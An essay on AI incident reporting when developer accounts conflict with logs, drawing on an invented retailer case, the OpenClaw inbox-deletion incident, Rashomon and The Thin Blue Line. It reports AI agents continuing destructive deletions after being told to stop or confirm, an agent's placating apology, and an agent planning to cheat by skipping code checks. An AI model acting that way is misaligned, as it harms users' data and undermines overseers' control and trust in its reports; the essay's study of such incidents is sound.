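# Rashomon, The Thin Blue Line and AI incident reports in which the developer's account conflicts with the logs

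## AI incident reports and their conflicting sources

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted against instructions, and gives the evidence for that account. AI developers, businesses that use AI systems, regulators, journalists and editors of public databases all write such reports. The writers seldom witness the event. They rely mostly on people who stand to gain or lose from the report, and on machine records that one of those people usually holds.

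In an invented case, a furniture retailer rents an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software, from its developer. One evening the retailer's office manager asks the agent to remove duplicate entries from the customer list. A few minutes later, the manager looks at the list on a phone, sees entries without duplicates disappearing, and types an order to stop. The agent continues until about 4,000 customer records are gone. When the retailer complains, the developer replies that no stop order reached the agent. The log, which the developer keeps on its own servers, lists the manager's request and then the deletions, with no message from the manager among them. When the manager asks the agent the next morning why it kept going, it answers that it saw the order and should have obeyed.

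The accounts can conflict without anyone lying. The phone may have dropped the message, or it may have reached a part of the developer's system that keeps no log. The manager may have typed the order later than they remember, after the last record had gone. The agent's answer may be just the kind of apology that a language model tends to produce when a user complains. But someone at the developer may also have removed a line from the log.

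A real case from February 2026 is similar in some ways. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta (getting AI systems to do what people intend), had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. By her account, it started deleting messages anyway. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post about it: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. Yue had tried the agent on a small "toy" list of emails before using it on her full inbox, and she called that a rookie mistake. She said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when the software shortens the older part of a long conversation to make room for more.

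### Accounts, testimony and findings

An account is one party's statement of what happened. The office manager and the developer have each given one. An account becomes testimony when somebody offers it as evidence and asks others to believe it on the word of whoever gave it. The manager's claim to have sent a stop order is testimony as long as only the manager's word supports it. A timestamped screenshot of the message would give the report's writer other evidence.

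A finding is a report's own statement of what happened. "The manager sent a stop order at 21:40" is a finding, and whoever writes it must show that it is true. "The manager says they sent a stop order at 21:40" only relays the manager's account.

Writers easily lose this distinction, as the Yue case shows. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, attributes the claims in *Incident 1542* (2026) to Yue, who "reported" that the agent attempted to delete emails and "said" that it had lost the instruction. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. The monitor's AI-generated entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), states without attribution that the agent ignored her commands and deleted hundreds of emails, though a notice on the page warns readers not to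 take it as the OECD's official view. According to Ahmed, the researcher Kate Crawford went further at a trade fair in Barcelona, telling the audience that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". All three versions appear to go back to Yue's own account, and her phrase about watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox" would fit any of them.

Sources sometimes disagree about whether an AI agent was responsible at all. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a project that collects reports of agent incidents and tries to reproduce them, cites a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. That is a reason to distrust the headline, but the broadcaster was investigating its own loss, so a careful reader would want to know what evidence its investigators had.

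The definition of an incident is also unsettled. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the OECD's definition, under which an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't is a "hazard". If an agent ignored a stop order but did no damage, the event would be a hazard at most. The AI Incident Database also includes near harms. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), its definition also refers to "alleged" harm, which leaves room for a dispute about whether the event happened at all. The wider scope makes more sense for contested events, because people can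 disagree just as strongly about a stop order when a backup has saved every record.

### Logs, transcripts and reconstructions

A log is a record that a machine writes while it runs, with details such as commands, messages and times. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". A transcript is the log of an AI agent's inputs, actions and outputs during one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, while OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as the "end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls, and reasoning steps". A tool call is the agent's request to another program, for instance to delete a row from a table.

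Even a full transcript of an agent's run may not match the state of the world afterwards. Anthropic illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The retailer can make the same check by comparing its customer list with the previous night's backup, without relying on anyone's version of events.

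Many transcripts also contain a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. The paper also cautions that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Still, if the furniture agent's chain of thought mentioned the user asking it to stop, that would be strong evidence against the developer's account.

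A reconstruction is a version of an event that someone puts together afterwards from accounts and records, and the reconstructing party is whoever does this and decides what goes into the report. The work takes more judgment than the word suggests. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) follows a security analyst who starts from a user's report of a failed task. The user says that the application drew on both a document store and the web. The analyst has a log with the task, the research plan, web links and requests to the language model's provider, but the log does not identify the code that ran. So the analyst matches log lines to the source code statements that print them, traces the program back from there, and finally infers from function names what the developer meant a piece of code to do.

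*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 forensic study of OpenClaw, explicitly separates evidence from judgment. Most of its steps recover material from the machine. In the last step, attribution, the investigator reasons from that material to classify each action by its origin. The user may have ordered the action directly, or the agent may have derived it from an ambiguous instruction or started it unprompted. The origin of some actions can't be determined. In the retailer's case, the deletions are not in dispute, but whether the agent misread "remove duplicates" or disobeyed depends on whether and when a stop order arrived.

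### Who holds what

An incident report usually draws on four sources: the developer, the user or victim, the AI system's own statements, and the logs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes incident reporting as a way for companies, users, victims and others with relevant information to inform the institutions that oversee AI products. These groups do not all have the same documents to support their accounts.

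The developer knows how the system works. It has documents on how it trained the model and what it changed in each version, and it often has the standing instructions that it places ahead of every conversation. A deployer, a business that puts the system to work as the retailer does, may come between the developer and the user. Ezell and colleagues point out that people outside these companies often cannot include such material in their reports because they have never had it. A user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include an identifier for the conversation, which lets the company look up the matching log, but outsiders cannot look it up. Ezell and colleagues judge that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

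Users know what they saw and did and which permissions they gave the agent, and they have access to their own devices and account settings. Their reports matter even though the industry is heavily automated. Yan and colleagues (2025), whose figures Sidhu and colleagues cite, examined production incidents in cloud services for generative AI and found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. Victims may know much less than users. The customers whose records vanished from the retailer's list saw nothing happen and may never learn that it did.

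The AI system makes some statements during the run, in its chain of thought and in messages to the user, and others later, when someone asks it to explain itself. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the reply from Yue's agent, which told her she was right to be upset and promised, "It won't happen again." The user can normally see such statements on screen, and whoever runs the agent may have them in a log, mixed in with everything else. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping them separate from the other log entries. In its design, the agent writes its own record of an investigation while three independent programs capture the commands it runs, its exchanges with tools and the changes it makes to files. After the session, a separate process compares the two records and scores how well they match, without the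 agent's involvement.

In practice, logs belong to whoever runs the machine. OpenClaw ran on Yue's own computer, so she could presumably get its session records. The furniture agent ran on the developer's servers, so the retailer has to ask the developer for the logs, and should ask soon because they may be deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) asks reporters to document everything in the agent's context, including where outside data came from, because text that an attacker has planted there may exist only while the agent runs.

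The EU's AI Act will help some deployers a little. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules, and the earliest now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The high-risk rules would probably not cover an agent that tidies a customer list.

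Incident reporting forms also do little to capture disputes. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose is more careful than most. It records whether the reporter is a developer, deployer, user or third party, and whether each date is known, estimated or unknown. But only one reporter fills it in, and it has no field for a conflicting account, so the office manager and the developer could each file a complete form that contradicts the other's.

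### Two films and an argument

Akira Kurosawa's *Rashomon* (1950) is a Japanese film in which four people, including a dead samurai speaking through a medium, give incompatible accounts of how the samurai died. Kurosawa never settles what happened.

Errol Morris's documentary *The Thin Blue Line* (1988) restages the 1976 murder of a Dallas police officer several times to follow different testimony. The film helped free Randall Dale Adams, whom a Texas jury had wrongly convicted of the murder.

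Someone who wanted to carry the methods of these films over to AI incidents would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. In a contested incident no single source, logs included, always settles what happened.
2. Setting attributed accounts side by side, and testing each against physical traces, gets nearer the truth than one narrative does.
3. This carries over from human witnesses to companies, users and AI systems.
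4. It still works when the reconstructing party has a stake in the result.

Therefore, those who write AI incident reports should assemble them this way.

An attributed account names whoever gave it. Physical traces are what the event left behind, apart from what people say about it: the missing rows, the phone's record of sent messages, and the log itself. The word "always" matters because, in this argument, a log sometimes settles a case, but a writer can't count on it.

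Each step of the argument is open to objection. The developer could reply that its log is complete and unaltered, so the report need only print it. An experienced investigator might say that one clear narrative from someone who has already weighed the accounts serves readers better than a stack of statements. A sceptic could reject the comparison with witnesses because the developer's account may have gone through a legal department and a language model generated the agent's apology, and neither is much like the account of a driver who passed a parked police car at night. The developer also has a stake in the result, but it is best placed to write up the retailer's case because it has the log. If the method fails when the developer uses it, the conclusion holds only for reports by outsiders, who would first have to get the log from the developer.

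## Rashomon and the unreliable flashback

*Rashomon* opens after witnesses have testified about a samurai's violent death in a forest. Three men are sheltering from a rainstorm under a ruined city gate in Kyoto, about a thousand years ago. Two of them, a woodcutter and a Buddhist priest, have just given evidence and can't make sense of what they heard in court. The third, a commoner, wants a story while he waits. They tell him what each witness said, and Kurosawa shows each version as a scene.

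The viewer therefore gets most of the testimony secondhand. The woodcutter and the priest recount at the gate what the bandit, the wife and the dead man told the court, and the woodcutter turns out to have lied to the court himself.

### Four accounts of one death

The accounts begin in much the same way. A bandit named Tajōmaru came across the samurai and his wife in the woods, tied the husband up and raped the wife. The samurai died there, but the accounts conflict on nearly everything that happened between the rape and his death.

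In his boastful account, the bandit says the wife fought him with a dagger but then gave in to him, and afterwards asked the two men to fight, promising to go with the winner. He says he untied the samurai and killed him in a sword fight. They crossed swords twenty-three times, he says, and no one else had ever lasted beyond twenty. When the court asks about the wife's dagger, he says he was foolish to forget it because it looked valuable.

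In the wife's version, the bandit left straight after the rape. She freed her husband, but he only stared at her with contempt. She approached him with the dagger in her hand, fainted, and woke to find it in his chest. She then tried and failed to drown herself in a pond.

The samurai, speaking through a medium, says the bandit asked his wife to marry him, and that she agreed but wanted her husband dead first. This shocked even the bandit, who offered to let the samurai decide whether she should live. She ran away. Hours later the bandit came back and untied the samurai, who stabbed himself with the dagger. Afterwards he felt someone pull it out of his chest, but he couldn't tell who.

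The woodcutter gives his account only at the gate. He says the samurai refused to risk his life for his wife, and the bandit then lost interest in her too. She taunted both men until they fought, badly and in obvious fear. The samurai lost his sword and begged for his life, and the bandit killed him.

| Teller | Who killed the samurai | Weapon | How the teller comes across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | The bandit, in a fair duel | Sword | Brave and irresistible |
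| Wife | Apparently the wife, around the time she fainted | Dagger | Wronged by both men |
| Samurai | The samurai himself | Dagger | Betrayed but honourable |
| Woodcutter | The bandit, in a clumsy fight | Sword | A bystander with no stake |

At most one of these accounts can be entirely true. The bandit and the woodcutter agree on the killer and the weapon but describe very different fights.

Oddly for suspects, the bandit, the wife and the samurai each claim responsibility for the samurai's death, as Deep Focus Review points out. The introduction to the essay collection *Rashomon Effects* (Davis, Anderson and Walls, 2015) nevertheless describes their testimonies as "self-exonerating". Both descriptions can be right, because the bandit admits to killing but not to cowardice, and the samurai would rather have killed himself than begged for his life. An interested party may care more about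 another charge than about the obvious one. A software company, for instance, might readily admit to a bug to keep attention away from a warning it had ignored.

*Modal reduction principles* (2024), a paper in mathematical logic, uses the film as a worked example and takes a similar view of the motives, reading all four tellers, including the woodcutter, as wanting to match the ideal of their own social role. The paper turns the testimonies into a graph in which each testimony is a point. An arrow runs from teller *x* to teller *y* if *y*'s view of the moral character of *x*'s conduct does not clash with *x*'s own. By that rule, no arrow should run from the bandit to the woodcutter, because the bandit describes himself as a bold fighter and the woodcutter describes him as a frightened one. Since the arrows depend on judgments of character rather than accounts of events, two witnesses can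 agree that the bandit killed the samurai with a sword and still have no arrow between them.

### The woodcutter and the dagger

In court, the woodcutter said only that he had found the body, with some belongings and a piece of rope nearby. He had no connection to anyone involved, so he seemed to be the ideal witness. At the gate, however, he says that the other three stories are false and insists that a sword killed the samurai, not a dagger. The commoner suspects that he knows more than he told the court. Under pressure, the woodcutter admits that he watched the whole crime and kept quiet to stay out of trouble.

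After the woodcutter tells his new version, the commoner remarks that this one is presumably meant to be true. The woodcutter answers that he doesn't tell lies. According to an essay published by Criterion, a distributor of classic films, he is the only one of the four tellers the audience knows has lied.

The men then hear a baby crying and find it abandoned at the gate. The commoner takes the kimono left with it, and the woodcutter calls him a thief. The commoner asks him what became of the dagger. The woodcutter has no answer, and the commoner concludes that he stole it.

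The theft would explain why the woodcutter kept quiet in court. It would also give him a reason to insist that the sword killed the samurai, because if the dagger did, somebody pulled it out of the body, and the woodcutter was there. But the theft doesn't show that he made up the fight, since he had no obvious motive to portray the bandit as a coward. His account needs checking point by point, and the parts involving the dagger deserve the most suspicion.

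### A court without a visible judge

The witnesses kneel in a bare courtyard and speak towards the camera. Viewers never see the judge or hear the questions, which they have to guess from the answers. They are in effect in the judge's place, but can't ask anything. Kurosawa never reveals what the court decided.

Much of this comes from "In a Grove", a short story that Ryūnosuke Akutagawa published in 1922. It consists of seven statements, with no narrator to compare them. The first four speakers address a police commissioner. The woodcutter speaks only once and says he saw no weapon. The wife says she stabbed her husband, whereas in the film she says she fainted. The dead man speaks last, and his statement ends with someone he can't identify pulling out the dagger.

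Kurosawa and his co-writer, Shinobu Hashimoto, suggested whose hand it might have been. They added the woodcutter's second account, the commoner who questions him, and the baby, and they took the gate and the title from another Akutagawa story, "Rashōmon" (1915). These additions let the audience watch someone challenge a witness, which Akutagawa's readers never see. The commoner has selfish reasons for wanting to show that everyone steals, but he finds out more about the witnesses than anyone else in the film.

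### What makes a flashback unreliable

An unreliable flashback is a film scene that shows a past event as a witness in the film describes it, with no guarantee to the viewer that the description is accurate. The bandit's duel in Rashomon may have gone exactly as he describes, but seeing it on screen is no reason to believe that it did.

Alfred Hitchcock's *Stage Fright*, also from 1950, uses the device differently. Near the start, a young man named Jonathan tells his friend Eve that his lover, a stage star, has killed her husband and come to him in a bloodstained dress, and Hitchcock shows this account as a flashback. Eve believes Jonathan, hides him and tries to prove the star's guilt. Her father notices that somebody has deliberately smeared the blood on the dress, and Jonathan burns the dress. Near the end, Jonathan admits that he was the killer. Some viewers felt cheated, and Hitchcock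 later told the director François Truffaut that he should never have put a lying flashback in the film.

The audience of *Stage Fright* sees one version and has little reason to doubt it until a confession reveals that it was false. Viewers of *Rashomon* learn from the wife's version that the bandit's may be false, but no later scene establishes what happened. The film scholar Stephen Prince notes in Criterion's *The Rashomon Effect* that countless films and television shows have borrowed the contradictory flashbacks. Many of these imitations end with the true version, so they resemble *Stage Fright* more than *Rashomon*.

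A filmed account persuades more than a spoken one because the audience can easily forget that someone is telling it. While Jonathan is talking, Eve can watch his face and judge him. Once the flashback starts, the audience is watching the star in her bloodstained dress instead of watching him tell the story. Film also has no running equivalent of "he says", which a writer can put in every sentence.

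A director also has to add detail. A witness can say only "we fought", but to film the fight, Kurosawa had to decide where each man stood, how he held his sword and when he stumbled. The result looks more complete than anything the witness could have said. The woodcutter's fight, with its shaking hands and long pauses, looks more lifelike than the bandit's duel. Viewers are probably more likely to believe it for that reason, but a lying witness could describe a clumsy fight as easily as a graceful one.

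A written account can have the same effect if it leaves out who made a claim. The OECD monitor's entry on Summer Yue's emails, for example, stated as fact what Yue had said about her agent.

### Lies, errors and flattering memories

An account can be wrong, or seem wrong, for several reasons, and an investigator has to look for different things in each case.

A liar knows that the statement is false and has a motive for making it. The woodcutter lied when he told the court he had only found the body. A liar may also change the story when someone points out what doesn't fit, as the woodcutter does at the gate.

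An honest error is false too, but the speaker believes it and gains nothing from it. The wife may not know how the dagger got into her husband's chest. If she has concluded that she must have put it there, she could be wrong without lying. Here it helps to ask what she could see and how long afterwards she spoke, but not to look for a motive.

A self-flattering memory falls between the two. The speaker believes it, but partly because it is pleasant to believe. Kurosawa thought this was what the film was about. The website Aphelis reprints his story of three assistant directors who came to his inn because they found the script baffling. He told them to read it again more carefully. When they wouldn't leave, he explained that "human beings are unable to be honest with themselves about themselves" and can't talk about themselves without embellishing. Davis and colleagues quote another line of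 his, about the human animal's "instinctive self-aggrandizement". Such a witness may be entirely sincere, so sincerity doesn't show that the account is accurate.

When accounts differ because of viewpoint, nobody has to be wrong. *Collateral Beliefs and the Rashomon Effect* (Tindale, 2016) examines how people's background beliefs affect what they experience and how they understand it. The wife saw contempt in her husband's stare, but a witness with other beliefs about marriage and honour might have seen shock. A report can include both descriptions without contradicting itself.

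The accounts in Rashomon disagree about whether the samurai died by a sword or a dagger, and whether he was killed or killed himself. Differences of viewpoint can't explain these contradictions, so somebody is lying or mistaken. People who call a dispute "a Rashomon" often mean only a difference of viewpoint, which explains little of the film.

### Whether the film allows for a truth

The American critic Pauline Kael called *Rashomon* "the classic film statement of the relativism, the unknowability of truth" (quoted by Criterion). The director Robert Altman drew a similar lesson from never learning which version is true, concluding that "it is all true and none of it's true" (quoted in *Everyone is selfish and dishonest*, Bugeja, 2017).

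Kael's phrase conflates two claims. A relativist thinks there is no fact about who killed the samurai beyond what each person perceived. Someone who calls the truth unknowable thinks there is such a fact but doubts that anyone can find it out.

Realists also hold that there is a fact about the death, which the witnesses are hiding from others or from themselves. Kurosawa's explanation to his assistants suggests this too, since people can only embellish something that was plainer to begin with. At the gate, the woodcutter and the priest are dismayed by the lying, which also fits, because the witnesses can lie about the death only if there is a truth about it. Reverse Shot's *Nothing but the Truth* grants that the film lends some support to the usual view that truth is unknowable or highly subjective, but it also notes how deeply the two men are disturbed by a world in which everyone lies or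 acts only out of self-interest.

Kurosawa did not always talk as though one version of events were true. When his actors kept asking which one was, he reportedly told them that the film explored multiple realities and not one particular truth. But Davis and colleagues say he often deflected questions about his intentions, and a director may also have practical reasons for not telling the actor who plays the bandit that the bandit is lying.

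The realist reading is still the better one. It accounts for the woodcutter's false testimony in court and for the dagger's disappearance, which has a true explanation even if no character gives it. Errol Morris takes the same position about the murder in *The Thin Blue Line*. But there can be a true answer that the available clues don't reveal, even to a clever viewer. Criterion's essay describes people who treat the film as a puzzle and expect the right answer to emerge once they have sorted the clues. The title of Akutagawa's story became an idiom in Japan, where people say that a matter is "in a grove" when conflicting statements keep the truth hidden.

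### The Rashomon effect

Outside Japan, the film's title became the idiom for conflicting accounts of the same event, and its meaning has drifted. The Sundae's *the rashomon effect effect* (2018) complains that pop psychology writers use the term carelessly and that it then spread to commentary on Trump and Brexit. Two scholarly uses are more precise.

The anthropologist Karl Heider applied the idea to ethnographers, researchers who live among a people and describe their way of life. In a famous dispute over Samoa, Margaret Mead described a relaxed adolescence in the 1920s, and Derek Freeman later described a strict and often violent society. They had worked on different islands and in different decades, and Mead had talked mostly with girls. Heider (1988), in *The Rashomon Effect*, argues that such disagreements often come from the circumstances of the fieldwork or from the researchers themselves.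 Examining how each researcher arrived at an account may then be more fruitful than trying to sort truth from error.

Heider's advice works well for broad descriptions of a society, which can differ without being false, but less well for yes-or-no questions. Asking how the office manager and the developer came by their accounts of the furniture agent is a sensible start, but if they disagree about whether the stop order reached the agent, one of them is wrong.

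Robert Anderson, who co-edited *Rashomon Effects*, sets stricter conditions. The witnesses must differ in perspective, their accounts must be equally plausible, and there must be an "absence of evidence to elevate one above others", as quoted from the book in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). There must also be social pressure to close the matter, because otherwise people could leave the question open. On this definition, two drivers who disagree about a traffic light are not in a Rashomon situation if a camera filmed the light.

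The film meets Anderson's conditions fairly well. A court has to decide what to do with the bandit, and the priest badly wants a reason to go on trusting people. Examining the wound closely might have shown whether a sword or a dagger made it, but no one mentions such an examination. The dagger might have helped too, but a witness apparently took it, so he is at least partly responsible for the lack of evidence.

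Machine learning researchers use the same term for something else. *Systemizing Multiplicity* traces this use to the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many different models can fit a problem with similar error rates. Two equally accurate models may disagree about a particular person, such as whether they will repay a loan. The paper attributes this to information lost in learning, which leaves gaps that more than one model can fill. As with Anderson, the evidence doesn't single out one version, but Breiman's term describes a set of models, not witnesses who disagree about an incident.

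### Where AI incidents differ

Disputes about AI incidents often fail Anderson's test, because machines leave records. Suppose the manager's phone shows that the stop order went out at 21:40, the developer's log shows that the agent received it a second later, and the deletions continue until 21:52. Both accounts may have sounded plausible beforehand, but the records favour the manager's, and the developer's claim that no order reached the agent is false.

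If the developer withholds the log, the retailer again lacks evidence. The developer may quote a few lines and ask the retailer to believe that the rest contains nothing relevant, but the retailer then has only the developer's word, and the quoted lines are part of that testimony. An incomplete log causes a similar problem, because a missing entry may mean only that the system never recorded that kind of event. An altered log may even support a false account.

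These cases differ in who lacks the evidence. If the system never recorded the message, the developer may know no more than the retailer. If the developer is withholding a complete log, it can look up the answer, and only outsiders are left with equally plausible accounts. Calling the second case "a Rashomon" would flatter the developer, since the phrase suggests that nobody could know. A report should list which records are missing, who has them, if anyone, and that party's stated reason for not producing them.

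*Rashomon* also gives reason to doubt that setting attributed accounts side by side is enough to bring a writer nearer the truth. Kurosawa presents four, and the viewer still doesn't know who killed the samurai. Comparing them is useful because it exposes the contradictions, but only the commoner's question about the missing dagger reveals that the apparently neutral witness had something to hide.

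## The Thin Blue Line and the use of re-enactment

Errol Morris went to Texas in 1985 to make a film about James Grigson, a psychiatrist who had testified for the prosecution in so many death-penalty trials that people called him Dr. Death. A Texas jury could impose the death penalty only if it expected the defendant to commit more violence, and Grigson would say he was one hundred per cent certain that the defendant would. Grigson encouraged Morris to interview men he had helped to condemn. One of them, Randall Dale Adams, said that the real killer was a boy who had testified against him.

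Morris had no particular reason to believe him, according to *Predilections* (Singer, 1989), a New Yorker profile that gives the fullest account of the case. Then Morris read the trial transcript and began to doubt the verdict. *The Thin Blue Line* took him about three years to make. Like *Rashomon*, it shows a killing several times. *Rashomon* never settles who did it, but the killing in *The Thin Blue Line* was real, and Morris thought he could find out who was responsible.

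### The murder of Robert Wood

At half past midnight on 28 November 1976, two Dallas police officers, Robert Wood and Teresa Turko, stopped a car driving without headlights. Wood walked up to the driver's window and the driver shot him five times. Turko fired at the car as it sped away, but she didn't get the licence number. The police spent weeks looking for a blue Vega, but the car was a Mercury Comet. They also brought in a hypnotist. In Morris's *The Thin Blue Line*, an internal affairs investigator recalls that Turko remembered a licence number under hypnosis, but it belonged to a hit-and-run car from earlier that night.

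The police got their lead in Vidor, a small town in east Texas, where sixteen-year-old David Harris had stolen the Comet and taken his father's pistol. After the shooting he told friends that he had killed a policeman in Dallas. He led the local police to the pistol, which was the murder weapon. Then he said he had only been bragging, and that the killer was Adams, a 28-year-old from Ohio with no criminal record.

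Adams and Harris agreed that they had met by chance that Saturday, drunk beer, smoked marijuana and gone to a drive-in cinema. Adams said they left at about half past nine and that Harris dropped him at his motel, where he went to bed. Harris said they left after midnight with Adams driving. He said that when the police stopped them, he slid down in his seat, and Adams took the pistol from under his own seat and fired.

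At the 1977 trial, the prosecutor, Douglas Mulder, held back three witnesses until the defence had presented its case. Emily Miller, her husband Robert and a man named Michael Randell all said they had driven past and seen Adams at the wheel. The jury sentenced Adams to death. Harris was too young for the death penalty. Three days before the execution date, the US Supreme Court granted a stay, according to Time's *Recrossing The Thin Blue Line*. The Supreme Court later overturned the sentence because of how the trial court had chosen the jury, and the governor commuted it to life in prison.

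### Letting the witnesses talk

Morris had been working as a private detective, and the agency's owner valued him mainly as a listener. For his films, Morris liked to seat people 49 inches from a camera that could not pan or zoom, and then say as little as possible, because most people find a long silence uncomfortable and fill it by talking.

In the middle of her interview with Morris, Emily Miller mentioned that she had failed to pick Adams out of a police lineup, although she had sworn at the trial that she had picked him. Morris said in a public lecture, *The Anti-Post-Modern Post-Modernist*, that she volunteered this without being asked. He waited until near the end of the interview to ask how she knew she had failed. She answered that a policeman had told her so and had pointed out the right man so that she wouldn't make the same mistake again.

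Morris credits his silence for the admission. His silence did prompt the first half, but she mentioned the policeman only because Morris asked her how she knew.

Robert Miller told Morris, "I really didn't see anything." Randell had told the jury that he was driving home from a basketball game, but he later said that he had been cheating on his wife that evening and was very drunk.

People seldom invent things that make them look like perjurers, so these admissions deserve some weight. But Emily Miller also told Morris that there were murders wherever she went, even around her house, and he concluded that she lived partly in a fantasy. She was no more reliable when she helped the defence, so her admission needed support from other evidence.

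### Staging the shooting

A re-enactment is a staged version of a past event, made to illustrate or test an account. Morris shot his at night with actors, on City Island in New York and in a Brooklyn garage, and used slow motion. He cast a dancer as Wood, who had spun round several times when the bullets hit him. The film shows the traffic stop repeatedly, and the details change with the testimony. Sometimes the driver has a passenger. In one version Turko stands behind the stopped car, and in another she is still in the patrol car.

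In his lecture, Morris calls these scenes "re-enactments of what people claimed that they had seen". He wanted them to conflict with each other. He told Feld (2020), in *Documentary Noir*, that he finds the word "reenacting" misleading because the scenes were certainly not there to illustrate what he believed had happened. Barry Scheck, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, compares the scenes to the visualizations that help jurors follow testimony.

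Viewers can still mistake a staged scene for a record. *Mirrors without Memories* (Williams, 1993) contrasts Morris with Oliver Stone, whose *JFK* mixes a bystander's real film of the Kennedy assassination with staged footage in the same style. The real film makes Stone's guesses seem more credible. Morris's scenes are silent and plainly theatrical, so the risk is smaller, but Morris recalls one reviewer who thought the director had been on the road that night and should have tried to stop the crime.

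### The milkshake and the drive-in

One of the re-enactments is about a milkshake that Turko had bought shortly before the stop. Police procedure required the second officer to get out and stand towards the rear of the stopped car. If Turko had done that, she would have had a fair view of the driver and her description would deserve some trust, but she could have seen very little from inside the patrol car.

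A police diagram of the scene marks a patch on the road as "chocolate liquid", from Turko's milkshake. Morris reasons that if she had already been out of the car when the driver fired, the milkshake would have been in the car or on the ground near the back. The diagram shows it where she would have thrown it while scrambling out, so she was probably still inside when the shots came.

Viewers tend to remember the film's slow-motion shot of the cup flying through the air, but the evidence is the diagram. Without it, the scene would show only how a milkshake might fall. Even with the diagram, the inference is uncertain, because Turko could have taken the drink with her and dropped it when she ran. Morris says "in all likelihood", and he told Feld it was his guess. The milkshake also can't show who fired. It bears only on how far to trust Turko, whom the film does not interview.

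This scene doesn't quite follow Morris's own rule, either. He says he used the thrown milkshake to emphasize his own view that Turko had stayed in the car. A scene that illustrates a witness's claim can look exactly like one that argues for the director's conclusion, so someone needs to tell the audience which it is watching.

The drive-in provided a better test, without any staging. Harris had testified that he and Adams left during a film called *Swinging Cheerleaders*, shortly after midnight. In the district attorney's files, Morris found a memorandum by Mulder's own chief investigator saying that there was no late showing that night and that the last film ended shortly after ten. So Harris's time was wrong by about two hours. This badly damages the only account that explained how Adams came to be in the car. It doesn't show that Adams was in bed at half past twelve, and by his own account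 his brother was asleep when he came in.

Investigators of an AI incident can sometimes repeat part of the event, which Morris couldn't do, by running the system again on its recorded inputs.

### Harris on tape

Morris says Harris missed one of their appointments because he was killing someone. Harris had broken into an apartment in Beaumont, abducted a woman and shot her boyfriend dead. By the time of their last interview, in a Dallas jail in December 1986, a jury had sentenced him to death for the murder.

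The film ends with an audio tape in which Morris asks Harris whether Adams is innocent. Harris says he is sure of it. When Morris asks how he can be sure, Harris replies, "Because I'm the one that knows." He adds that Adams may be in prison only because Adams didn't have a place for him to stay that night.

Harris never quite says on the tape that he shot Wood. By then he had also told at least two other stories, the boast to his friends and the accusation against Adams. He was already facing execution, so he had less reason to protect himself, though he may have enjoyed the attention. The tape is persuasive because it fits well with facts that don't depend on his honesty. He had stolen the car, knew where the gun was, and had claimed the killing before he blamed Adams.

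Two years later, Harris testified in court that he had been alone in the car. In a videotaped interview that Adams's lawyer submitted as evidence, he said his finger was on the trigger as Wood walked up. Texas had still not charged Harris with the murder when Adams left prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Thin Blue Line’ Suspect Freed, Faces New Trial*.

### What the court found

On 1 March 1989 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals set the conviction aside. Judge Duncan's opinion in *Ex Parte Adams* (1989) is much drier than the film and in some ways more shocking. It rests entirely on Emily Miller's testimony.

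About a week after the murder, on the day the police publicised a $20,000 reward, Miller gave them a written statement. She described the driver as either Mexican or a light-skinned Black man, with an afro about three inches high, but Adams was white. The trial court had ordered the prosecution to hand over anything favourable to Adams, and Mulder swore there was nothing. By the time the defence learned of the statement, Miller had left the witness stand. Adams's lawyers asked to recall her, but Mulder told the judge she had moved to Illinois, and the judge kept the statement out of evidence. She was in a Dallas motel, and Mulder's file contained her telephone bill from there, with his notes on it.

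The court also found that Miller had picked a different man at the lineup and that the officer in charge had then told her Adams's number. At the trial, with the jury out of the room, she swore that she had identified Adams without help. Mulder said he hadn't known any of this. The court held that this made no difference because police and prosecutors work as one team, so what the officer knew counted as known to Mulder.

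The judges applied two tests, and Adams met both. For the hidden statement, they asked whether there was a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The test for the false testimony was easier for Adams to meet, because the conviction could stand only if the court was sure, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the lie had not contributed to it.

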